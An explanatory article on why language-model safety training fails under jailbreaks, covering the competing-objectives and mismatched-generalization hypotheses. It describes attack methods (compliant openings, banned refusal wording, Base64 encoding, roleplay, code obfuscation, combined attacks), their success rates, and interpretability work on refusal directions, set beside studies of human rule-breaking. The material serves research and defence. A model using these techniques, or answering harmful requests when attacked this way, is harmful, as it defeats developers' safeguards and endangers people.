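# Competing objectives and mismatched generalization: two ways norms fail in people and in language models

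## What are competing objectives and mismatched generalization?

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are two explanations for a common failure of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model trained to refuse harmful requests does so in ordinary use, but may answer when someone rewords a request. Under competing objectives, another goal from the model's training outweighs the training to refuse. Under mismatched generalization, the training to refuse does not extend to that kind of request, though the model can answer it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed both as hypotheses about the chatbots of that year, and researchers who study attacks on models still use them as categories.

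People fail in ways that sound similar. Someone may know that a rule forbids an act and do it anyway because something else matters more at that moment. Or they may not think of the rule because the situation looks nothing like the ones in which they learned it. Comparing people with models requires terms that apply to both. A norm is a rule of conduct that a person has internalized or that a developer has trained a model to follow. A norm failure is an act that violates a norm the person or model ordinarily follows. A thief with no scruples about theft does not commit a norm failure by stealing, nor does a model commit one by complying with a request it was never trained to refuse.

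### How a model comes to refuse

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide the training of a language model into three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Nobody needs to label the text, because the right answer is whatever token comes next. The model learns grammar, facts, foreign languages and programming this way, as well as many odd formats that nobody set out to teach. It also picks up the biases and abuse in the text.

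A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. The second stage of training, instruction tuning, teaches it to do so with examples of instructions and good responses. Jain and colleagues say the resulting model will attempt any task that someone can phrase as an instruction, as long as it has the ability.

The third stage, safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. The comparisons usually cover helpfulness as well as harm. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes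 how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected the two kinds of comparison separately. Some workers picked the most helpful answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and ranked the results.

The model learns to refuse harmful requests, typically with a short and fairly uniform statement that it cannot help. A jailbreak is a reworked request that gets around this refusal. In Wei and colleagues' definition, the model refuses an original request P, and the attacker submits a modified request P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. Their attacker types into an ordinary chat window and has no access to the model's internals or training data. In a successful jailbreak, the model competently does what its developer trained it not to do. This differs from most errors in machine learning because the model has not misread anything in the usual sense.

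### Two ways for safety training to fail

A chatbot is trained to predict text well, follow instructions, and be safe. On most requests these goals agree. A jailbreak that exploits competing objectives uses a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean doing badly at either predicting text or following instructions.

Wei and colleagues built two families of attack to show how that works. In one, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful, compliant phrase. The model writes the phrase because the instruction looks harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. In the ordinary text used for pretraining, a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the model is likely to continue with an answer. In the other family, the user sets style rules that happen to exclude the words normally used in refusals. Following the rules makes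 every usual way to begin a refusal less likely, so the model begins an answer instead. Once it has begun, it is again unlikely to switch abruptly to a refusal, because such reversals are rare in ordinary text.

The cause, on this account, lies in the quantity that training maximizes. Wei and colleagues point to the objective behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 inherited. In outline it is

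reward − β × (distance from the base model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where the reward stands for human preferences and β and γ set how much the other two terms count. The second term holds the model close to what it was before RLHF, and the third keeps it good at predicting ordinary text. Safety enters through the reward alone, and even there it shares the space with helpfulness. So the trade-off is present during safety training itself, however well the developer carries it out. The tension between helpfulness and refusal is still something that evaluators measure: the index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December 2026 scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would be safe and useless.

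Mismatched generalization instead arises because safety training is narrower than pretraining. Pretraining covers nearly the whole written internet, while safety training covers a far smaller and more uniform set of examples, mostly in English and in plain prose. A model therefore has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. The standard example is Base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. Large models learn to read it during pretraining, but safety examples probably contain no harmful requests written in it. Other examples are simple ciphers, unusual output formats, sensitive words broken into pieces, and languages that are rare in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives rare languages as its example of safeguards failing to generalize.

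Peláez-González and colleagues add a reason to expect the mismatch to persist. Developers can scrape pretraining data, but people have to produce preference data by hand. As a result, when a model gains a new kind of input, such as images, its abilities tend to spread faster than its refusals.

Mismatched generalization and competing objectives need different fixes. If a model answers encoded requests because its safety training contained none, adding some should help. But more examples of this sort don't resolve the conflict when the model answers because following instructions outweighed safety.

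### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested the hypotheses in April and May 2023 on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tried 30 ways of presenting a request, including leaving it unchanged. The main test set had 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The developers had therefore already considered these kinds of request. The researchers checked the strongest attacks on a second set of 317 requests, which GPT-4 wrote and which was kept unseen until data collection was over. Both leading models refused every request in this second set when asked directly.

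Wei and colleagues labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic harmful answer, or unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the figures measure whether the models failed to refuse but give little indication of how dangerous the answers were. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered under some of the versions the researchers tried.

| Version of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
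|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Compliant opening requested | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Neutral greeting requested instead | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Wording of refusals forbidden | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both encoded | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the reply encoded | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 3% |

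The evidence for competing objectives comes from two ablations, which are repeat runs with the part of the attack thought to make it work removed or reversed. If the compliant opening works because refusals rarely follow it, a neutral greeting in the same place should be much less effective. GPT-4 answered 22% of requests with the compliant opening and 6% with the greeting. If forbidding the language of refusal works by making refusal less likely, reversing the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers should undo the effect. GPT-4 answered 25% of requests under the original rules and none under the reversed ones.

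The results for the forbidden wording are fairly convincing, since Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same pattern. The results for the opening are weaker. On GPT-4 the gap is seven requests against two, and Claude answered no requests under either version, so it offers no comparison. The ablations could also be explained without any conflict. A request for a strange, gleeful opening is probably further from anything in the safety data than a request for a greeting, and a model might fail on it for that reason. The ablations show that the content of the added instruction matters, but the explanation of why it matters is an inference from how developers train models.

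If the mismatched generalization hypothesis is right, a model should become vulnerable to encoded harmful requests when it becomes able to read them. Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4 fit this prediction. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow encoded requests. It gave unclear responses to 91% of them and also failed a harmless control question in the same encoding. GPT-4 could read the encoding, passed the control question, and answered 34% of the harmful requests.

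Yet GPT-4 refused the other 66%. When only the request was encoded and the reply could be in plain text, it refused 88% and answered 9%, or three requests out of 32. Safety training had evidently carried over partly to encoded text, even if no developer had intended it to. Most of the attack's strength came from encoding both the request and the reply. Wei and colleagues take the effect of encoding the reply as a sign that what the model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse, and they note that the compliant opening relies on the same property. Their main example of mismatched generalization thus seems to involve competing objectives as well.

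Attacks that deliberately combined techniques worked far better than single techniques. One attack asked for a particular opening, forbade refusal wording, encoded the request, constrained the style and asked for website content. It got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the curated requests and Claude to answer 81%. On the 317 held-out requests, GPT-4 answered 93% and Claude 87%. For each of the 32 curated requests, at least one of the tested attacks worked on each model.

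One result is relevant to both hypotheses. A popular role-play attack that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appears to have trained against harmful role play. But under the same role play, Claude also refused to answer the harmless control question, which asked for the name of a mythical creature. The training seems to have taught Claude to refuse the role-play format as much as harmful requests.

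The study could not establish what caused any particular failure. Wei and colleagues worked from the outputs of closed models and describe their own confirmation as indirect. They did not know what the safety data contained, so they used words like "likely" and "plausible" when explaining the encoded requests. A model can give the same answer, word for word, whether a norm was outweighed or never extended to the request, so the label on an attack mostly reflects the idea its designer started from.

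Jain and colleagues got around the missing training data by training a small model on an artificial language of their own. Every instruction in it applies an operation to some material, and harm depends on the combination. Designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is fine, for example, but designing a bomb is not. This let them create each failure mode deliberately. For mismatched generalization, they left certain operations out of safety training but included others with exactly the same functions. For competing objectives, they put a permitted and a forbidden task in one instruction, either by pairing two operations or by making the material ambiguous between safe and unsafe. Under one of the stronger safety-training methods, the attacks with ambiguous material succeeded 97.2% of the time and those with paired operations 31.5%, with the mismatched-generalization attacks in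 between, so the failure mode alone does not predict how strong an attack will be. The experiment shows that either cause can be enough to produce failures in a model whose training is fully known, although successful attacks of both kinds resembled safe requests inside the network.

### The two predictions

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not by themselves fix either failure. A conflict built into the objective remains at any size, and scale could worsen the mismatch because a bigger model acquires new abilities that safety training may not cover. They also concluded that models need what they call safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards must be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, will let through a harmful exchange written in it.

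The claim about scale has held up well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that, among small models, two kinds of attack written in meaningful text succeeded more often on the larger ones (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50), and attributed this to larger models understanding the attacks better. Wei and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for encoded requests. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) also reports that some automated attacks succeeded more often on larger models, though robustness declined less with size among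 GPT models, which had heavier safety training.

There is less direct evidence for parity. The AI Security Institute describes the scenario that Wei and colleagues had in mind, in which an attacker and a model converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot follow. The Institute gives this as one way a more capable system may be easier to attack, but does not say how often it happens.

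Safeguards have improved, which neither prediction ruled out. The Institute's testers needed about ten minutes of expert work to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. At the end of 2025, they still reported a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system they had tested. By July 2026, that was no longer the general pattern. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while reliably jailbreaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300.

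This spread among models of the same generation fits the Institute's view that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. It is less relevant to the stronger suggestion in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks may be inherent in existing safety training methods, because several companies now add separate monitoring systems to their models. A system can resist an attack because the monitor caught what the model's own training missed.

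### Later versions of the division

Researchers have kept the two categories but disagree, mostly implicitly, about the boundary between them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses Wei and colleagues' 2023 scheme unchanged to organize the attacks it defends against. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also adopts the scheme, but treats combined techniques as a test of mismatched generalization, on the theory that a compound request falls outside the range of safety training even when each of its parts falls within it. Wei and colleagues had built their combinations from both failure modes.

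The fullest revision is the taxonomy of Peláez-González and colleagues, which redefines the two modes by regions of training data. The preference data covers a much smaller area than the pretraining data and contains a region of helpful responses and a region of harmful ones. Competing objectives occur where these two regions overlap, because a response there is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization covers the pretraining data that lies outside the preference data. The taxonomy adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful region where examples are too sparse. In those parts, a small change to the prompt, such as a paraphrase or a string of meaningless characters found by automated search, may be enough to make the model answer. A fourth category holds mixed attacks, including the attacks from *Jailbroken*.

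The map makes the definitions more exact in principle, since one could check whether a given request falls inside the preference data. In practice, developers of closed models do not publish the data, and the new boundary is unclear. Sparse coverage and no coverage differ by degree, so much of what the taxonomy calls lack of robustness could also be classed as a mild mismatch. The classification of a compliant opening also depends on how it gets into the reply. When a user asks the model to write one, Wei and colleagues count it as competing objectives. When an attacker with deeper access inserts the same words directly into the model's reply, Peláez-González and colleagues count it as mismatched generalization of the output, because safety training seldom covers replies that have already begun to comply. Much of what happens next is most likely the same in both cases.

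Safety may generalize less well than capability even when training covers both equally, so the narrow safety data that Wei and colleagues blamed may not be the whole cause of the mismatch. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), Slutzky, Slor and colleagues trained agents, systems that act over many steps, to imitate either a teacher that performed tasks safely or one that performed them without regard for safety. The tasks included flying a simulated quadcopter to a target and handling customer-relations work with a language model. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

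They argue that the safe way to do a task depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than the direct way does. If the target moves a little, the direct route to it also moves a little, but the safe route may have to go around the other side of an obstacle. They prove a version of this for a simple class of control problems, where in many cases the best safe policy can change more sharply with the task than the best unsafe one. Functions that change sharply are harder to learn from examples. Safety in this work means avoiding marked hazards and coping with disturbances, which is different from refusing to help with a crime. But if the result carries over to language models, filling the gaps in their safety data would reduce the mismatch without eliminating it.

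All of these versions depend on a description of the training, and no one has one for a person's moral upbringing. A developer can at least say which stage taught refusal, roughly how large it was and what else the model was optimized for. A person's competing goals include fear, loyalty and fatigue, which appear in no objective function. Matching a human failure to one of the modes is therefore an interpretation, and it needs signs that could count against it. Candidates for competing objectives are easy to find, such as the volunteers in the obedience experiments of the 1960s who kept giving what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Candidates for mismatched generalization are harder to name, because the person must hold the norm and be able to handle the situation, yet still not apply the norm to it.

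## How can one tell which kind of failure has occurred?

When a clerk gives out a customer's home address, one cannot tell from the act alone whether the clerk set aside the rule against it or never thought of the rule. Psychologists who studied moral behaviour and industrial accidents had to separate such cases, and two of the distinctions they drew show what to look for.

### Where a norm can fail in a person

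James Rest, an American psychologist, proposed in the early 1980s that a moral act depends on four processes. Sensitivity is noticing that a situation has moral stakes, including who might get hurt, what one could do, and what would follow. Judgement is deciding which course of action is right. Motivation is putting that course ahead of the other things one wants. Implementation is carrying it out, which the Center for Ethical Education at the University of Notre Dame describes as taking several steps toward a moral goal and persevering. The processes influence one another, but a person can be good at one and bad at another. For example, people who reason well about moral dilemmas are only moderately more likely to behave well.

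Competing objectives corresponds to a failure of motivation, in which the person knows that the norm applies but overrides it. Mismatched generalization corresponds mainly to a failure of sensitivity, in which the person never recognizes that the case falls under the norm. It can also arise in judgement, when someone notices that another person may get hurt but believes that the rule covers only other sorts of case. Either way, the scope of the norm (the range of cases to which the person applies it) is too narrow.

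Failures of implementation are harder to classify. Giving in to a fifth request after refusing four looks like a case of competing objectives that develops over time. Someone who wants to refuse but doesn't know how to do it without making a scene lacks a skill, which fits neither kind of failure.

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, divided failures by intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he defines a mistake as an action that goes as intended but misses its goal because the plan was inadequate. Some mistakes happen in situations that look familiar, when a person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one. Others happen in situations new to the person. One of Reason's examples is a junior doctor who means to prescribe safely but gives a patient with kidney disease the usual dose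 of a drug, not realizing that such patients need less.

A violation, by contrast, is a deliberate departure from a safety rule. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason writes that most people who commit violations intend no harm. They weigh benefits such as saving time or meeting a deadline against risks that seem remote. British Rail, for instance, forbade shunters to stand between railway wagons while an engine was pushing the wagons together. But some couplings were too short to connect except while the buffers were compressed, so the shunters stood there anyway, and some of them died every year.

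Violations look like competing objectives and mistakes look like mismatched generalization, but Reason's own cases show that the two can be hard to separate. The operators at Chernobyl knew they were switching off safety systems, but apparently did not understand the physics that made it disastrous. Reason calls this a "misvention", a mistaken circumvention. In another case, which he says has happened several times, an inspector on an oil pipeline jumps into a pit and collapses from poisonous gas. His colleague has been trained to stay out and radio for help, but jumps in after him. The impulse to save a friend is a strong competing goal, but the colleague has also never met the situation outside training and may not have recognized it as the one he was trained for.

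Reason was also writing about procedures, which someone else imposes and a worker may never have internalized. When petrochemical workers explained why people ignored written procedures, some said the job would not get done otherwise, and some said people did not know the procedure existed. Only the first explanation could describe a norm failure, because people cannot hold a norm they have never heard of.

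### Four tests

Both divisions depend on whether the person or model recognized that the norm applied. Recognition can't be observed directly in a person, but it should have observable effects, and these should differ between the two kinds of failure. One can test a model for the same effects.

| Test | Prediction if another goal outweighed the norm | Prediction if the norm did not reach the case |
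|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the norm applies | The agent says yes | The agent says no, or is surprised |
| Look for conflict | Hesitation, protest or excuses | None until someone points out the norm |
| Remove the pressure but leave the case in its unusual form | The norm returns | The failure continues |
| Keep the pressure but restate the case plainly, or recall the norm | The failure mostly continues | The norm returns |

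Asking people whether the rule applied is the most direct test, but also the easiest to spoil, because a question like "does the rule against disclosing personal data apply here?" supplies the connection they may have missed. Someone who says yes may be speaking from hindsight, and someone who says no may be making an excuse, because ignorance is less shameful than disobedience. It helps to ask a second group of people, who read about the case but do not have to act in it. Even an honest no can mean that the person considered the rule and judged it wrong for the situation. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure sent the crew to the galley, and most of those who obeyed died. Some divers climbed down to the sea instead and survived. James Reason calls their disobedience a "correct violation".

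Visible conflict is good evidence of competing objectives. Many of the volunteers in the obedience experiments of the 1960s showed distress while they went on giving shocks, which is hard to explain if they saw nothing wrong. The absence of visible conflict is much weaker evidence against competing objectives. Reason observes that a violation people first commit out of necessity often turns out to be the easier way to work and becomes a habit, which they then follow with little thought. A warning in a model's answer is not clear evidence of conflict either, because the model may add one because its training rewarded warnings, whether or not anything inside it favored refusal.

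One has to identify the pressure before removing it, and it need not come from a person giving orders. Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in how much they violated rules: whether they expected to do so, whether they saw an opportunity to work in a better way, how skilled they felt, and how well the work was planned. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67%. If the pressure came from a badly planned job, a researcher who sent the supervisor away and saw no change might wrongly conclude that pressure was not the cause.

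The last test includes both restating the case and recalling the norm, but these have different effects. A plain restatement only makes the case easier to recognize. A reminder does this too, but it may also give the norm more weight with someone who had already recognized the case.

### An example with both causes at once

The tests work best when a researcher varies pressure and form separately. Suppose that 400 clerks at an insurance company normally follow the rule against disclosing medical details. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The researcher randomly assigns 100 of them to each of four versions of a request. In the two plain versions, a caller asks for a customer's diagnosis. In the two unfamiliar versions, the caller asks the clerk to sort a list of customers in a way that reveals the diagnosis. One version of each kind adds pressure by making the caller a senior manager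 who is angry and in a hurry. The table shows how many clerks out of each 100 disclose the diagnosis.

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 | 34 |
| Unfamiliar request | 24 | 74 |

Pressure alone adds 30 failures, which are candidates for competing objectives. The unfamiliar form alone adds 20, which are candidates for mismatched generalization. When both are present, 74 clerks fail, more than the 54 that would fail if the two effects added up (4 + 30 + 20).

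Removing the pressure would reduce those 74 to 24, and restating the request plainly would reduce them to 34. Both tests come out positive, so a researcher who ran only one would probably blame whichever cause that test was designed to detect.

One can also estimate how many of the 74 clerks needed both causes to fail. Assume that a clerk who fails an easier version would also fail a harder one. If the group that would fail from pressure alone and the group that would fail from the form alone share only the 4 clerks who fail every version, a total of 54 would fail with just one cause present. If the larger group contains everyone in the smaller, the total is 34. So between 20 and 40 clerks disclose the diagnosis only because both causes are present, and for them it makes no sense to ask which one was responsible. Perhaps they only half notice that sorting the list is a disclosure, which makes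 the rule easier to set aside under pressure.

Something similar may explain why the combined attacks of Wei and colleagues were so much stronger than single ones, though an attack that uses five techniques at once does not show what each contributed. Models have one advantage over people as subjects, because a researcher can give the same model all four versions of a request, each with no memory of the others, and see which requests fail only when both causes are present. A clerk would remember answering an earlier version, and that could change the next answer.

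### Reminders and promises

The largest recent trial of reminding people about a norm tested honesty oaths. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game for real money. Participants earned an income by sorting numbers, reported it themselves and paid a charity 35% of what they reported. They could report less than they had earned. Most first had to agree to one of 21 honesty oaths, while a control group took no oath.

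People who took no oath reported 82.3% of their income on average, and people who took any oath reported 86.2%. Ten of the 21 oaths made a statistically significant difference. The most effective oath was one of the plainest, a promise to be honest in reporting the final income from the sorting task. People who took it reported 89.7% of their income, and the share who under-reported fell from 31.3% to 18.5%. The best result among many treatments tends to be an overestimate, but correcting for this only reduced this oath's estimated effect from 8.5 percentage points to 7.4.

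Oaths that named the act, stated that misreporting was forbidden or explained what counted as dishonest were among the most effective, while appeals to trust, empathy or the participant's good character did little. If people had known they were cheating and simply wanted the money, one might expect the appeals to work at least as well as the definitions. The pattern suggests that some of the cheating depended on it being unclear whether misreporting counted as cheating. But the evidence is limited, because none of the elaborated oaths was significantly better than a basic promise to be honest after correction for multiple comparisons.

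The vagueness also may not have been a failure of recognition. Zickfeld and colleagues rely on a theory that people cheat as long as they can justify it and still think well of themselves. On that theory, cheaters have some idea that the norm applies but prefer not to think about it closely, and a specific oath takes away their excuse. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the promise, because no group read the oath without committing to it. People who reported more slowly evaded more tax, which might mean they felt conflicted, but working out a false figure also takes time.

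The people who cheated after taking the best oath are easier to classify. Nearly one in five of those who took it under-reported, despite having specifically promised not to. Unless they made an honest mistake about the amount, it is hard to see how they could have failed to recognize the norm.

For a model, the counterpart of an oath is a safety reminder, a line next to the user's request repeating the rule against helping with harm. If the reminder restores refusal, the result is as ambiguous as it is with an oath. The reminder may help the model recognize the request, but it is also another instruction to a model trained to follow instructions, so it could make the model refuse without improving recognition. Translating a disguised request back into plain language is a cleaner test because it adds no instruction to comply or refuse.

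### Looking for recognition inside a model

Anyone can inspect the internal workings of an open model, so researchers can study more than its behaviour. The model turns each token in a prompt into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list in each of a few dozen layers. If the model treats harmful and harmless requests differently, the difference should show up in these numbers.

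The usual way to find it is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation h at the same layer and token position each time, and compute

d = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts)

v = d ÷ (length of d)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. If activations had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), then d would be (4, 0) and v would be (1, 0). A new prompt with the activation (4, 7) would score 4 along v, close to the harmful average of 5. Its second number would not affect the score. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Researchers can also add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering, to see whether its behaviour changes.

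Earlier work had used this method to find a refusal direction. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that the result depends on where in the prompt one measures. A chat program inserts a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without those tokens. This suggested that refusal forms only at those tokens, after the model has processed the request.

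They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The informative cases were the errors, meaning harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the errors grouped by content, so the activations for a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the errors grouped by behaviour, and the activations for the same request resembled those for requests the model was about to accept. The difference of means gives the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

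Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a version of the asking test. After each request, they added a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally doesn't change it.

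This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "No" is also a word of refusal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, the model is asked about making a bomb and correctly answers "Certainly", but with the refusal direction added it answers "No", as though bombs were harmless. Presumably the steering made the word more likely without changing any judgement. In reply to a reader's comment, Zhao and colleagues accept that what they call refusal may be a shallow tendency to produce refusing words, and not a decision to decline. The objection doesn't apply to the result for the harmfulness direction, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. But the asking test can still mislead when used on a model, because the model's answer can change while the judgement behind it stays the same.

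Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal alone, and it correctly classified 75% of the requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, a model from Alibaba. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this task, correctly classified 17.8%. Qwen2 evidently had information about the harm in these requests that it did not act on, which is about the strongest evidence of an override that this kind of measurement can provide. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

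### Three jailbreaks, three patterns

If competing objectives and mismatched generalization differ inside a model, attacks that exploit them should leave different traces. Competing objectives should leave the harmfulness signal present but the refusal signal weak, while mismatched generalization should leave both weak because the model has not detected the harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) measured both signals for three families of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Its results can serve as a test of the 2023 categories, though that was not the paper's purpose.

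| Attack | Harmfulness signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | While writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing (the model plays a character) | Active | Suppressed | Both signals strong |
| Code obfuscation (a programming task hides the request) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both signals moderate |
| Semantic rewriting (another model keeps rewording the request) | Suppressed | Active | Both signals strong |

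Persona framing and code obfuscation match the two predictions, but semantic rewriting fits neither. The model shows no sign of registering harm, yet it shows the signal that normally precedes a refusal and then answers anyway, so an active refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Chua and colleagues write at one point that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but their own result for rewriting contradicts this. One possible explanation is the shallowness that Zhao and colleagues conceded: a reworded request might still activate the vocabulary of refusal without leading the model to decline.

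The last column comes from a second pair of directions, which Chua and colleagues computed from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. To get harmful replies for comparison, they removed the refusal direction and had the model answer. After persona framing and semantic rewriting, both signals returned strongly once the model began its reply. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes what it is producing, but too late to change course. If they are right, semantic rewriting causes a recognition failure that ends partway through the reply, much as a person might realize in mid-sentence that they are giving away a secret.

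This result warrants caution because the plotted values come from the token at which each type of attack scored highest, which favours finding a recovery. A direction computed from harmful text will also respond to harmful text, so it is less surprising that the model represents what it has just written than the word "recognizes" suggests.

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the recognition and refusal signals would rise together on harmful inputs, both while reading and while writing. This helps with diagnosis because tying refusal to recognition should stop attacks that leave recognition intact but do little against attacks that prevent it. On Llama, the success rate of semantic rewriting fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, persuasion from 65.5% to 1.0%, and requests nested inside a story from 24.5% to 1.0%. Code obfuscation fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0%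 on Qwen. Ordinary training on the same prompts and refusals was less effective on average, made the code attack more successful, and more than doubled refusals of harmless requests on one of the two benchmarks. The coupled model refused fewer harmless requests on that benchmark than the original model did.

As the two-mode account would predict, code obfuscation still worked after the training. Chua and colleagues explain that their method can only strengthen an existing signal, and these requests produced almost none. They suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions, which is the remedy one would expect for a gap in coverage. Two results complicate this explanation. Semantic rewriting also suppressed the harmfulness signal, yet the training stopped most of these attacks, perhaps because the refusal signal was still active and could be strengthened. And on the larger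 Llama-3.1-70B, the code attack's success rate fell much further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, possibly because that model recognized more of the disguised requests before the training.

### Roleplay under closer examination

HARC measured persona framing as a whole. Chowdhury, Chang and Li studied the parts of such framing separately in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026). They put harmful requests inside four fixed roleplay settings and gave them to four open models. For each request, they also wrote a harmless version with the same topic and format. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests when given them without roleplay, but at most 10.4% inside the roleplay, even though the requests were still stated plainly.

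The twins make it possible to measure how much of the distinction between harmful and harmless survives the roleplay. Let r be the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for their twins without roleplay, and let δ be the same difference with roleplay. The score is

ρ = (δ · r) ÷ (r · r)

where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. A score near 1 means that the distinction is as strong as it was without roleplay, and a score near 0 means that little of it remains. Measured over the tokens of the request, Chowdhury and colleagues call the score harmfulness retention. Measured over the tokens that introduce the model's reply, they call it refusal transfer.

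On one of the two sets of requests, when roleplay had turned a refusal into an answer, harmfulness retention in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80, but refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model refused despite the roleplay, refusal transfer was 0.26 to 0.30. So most of the distinction was still present at the request but had largely gone by the time the reply began, and it had faded less when the model refused. Competing objectives would produce this pattern, which also agrees with the persona result in HARC. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence from Qin and colleagues, who found that models in a role sometimes complied even though their written reasoning acknowledged the risk, which under the asking test counts as saying that the norm applied.

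This correlation doesn't show that the fading signal causes the compliance, so Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at the start of the reply. Adding back what the roleplay had removed restored refusal, in some settings for every request. Removing the corresponding direction from bare harmful requests reduced refusal, and in the most extreme setting the model stopped refusing 96.8% of them. These figures are exploratory because the researchers used the same requests to find the direction and to test it. In a later experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they used held-out requests and replaced the outputs of three small components with the outputs those components produce when the roleplay has no scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points.

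So activity at the start of the reply influences whether the model refuses. It is less certain that the edits restore the influence of recognized harm. Some of them made the models refuse nearly everything. One edit against the scenario raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and by 87.4 points in Google's Gemma. An edit that makes a model more likely to refuse in general would also raise refusals of harmful requests, whether or not the model had recognized the harm.

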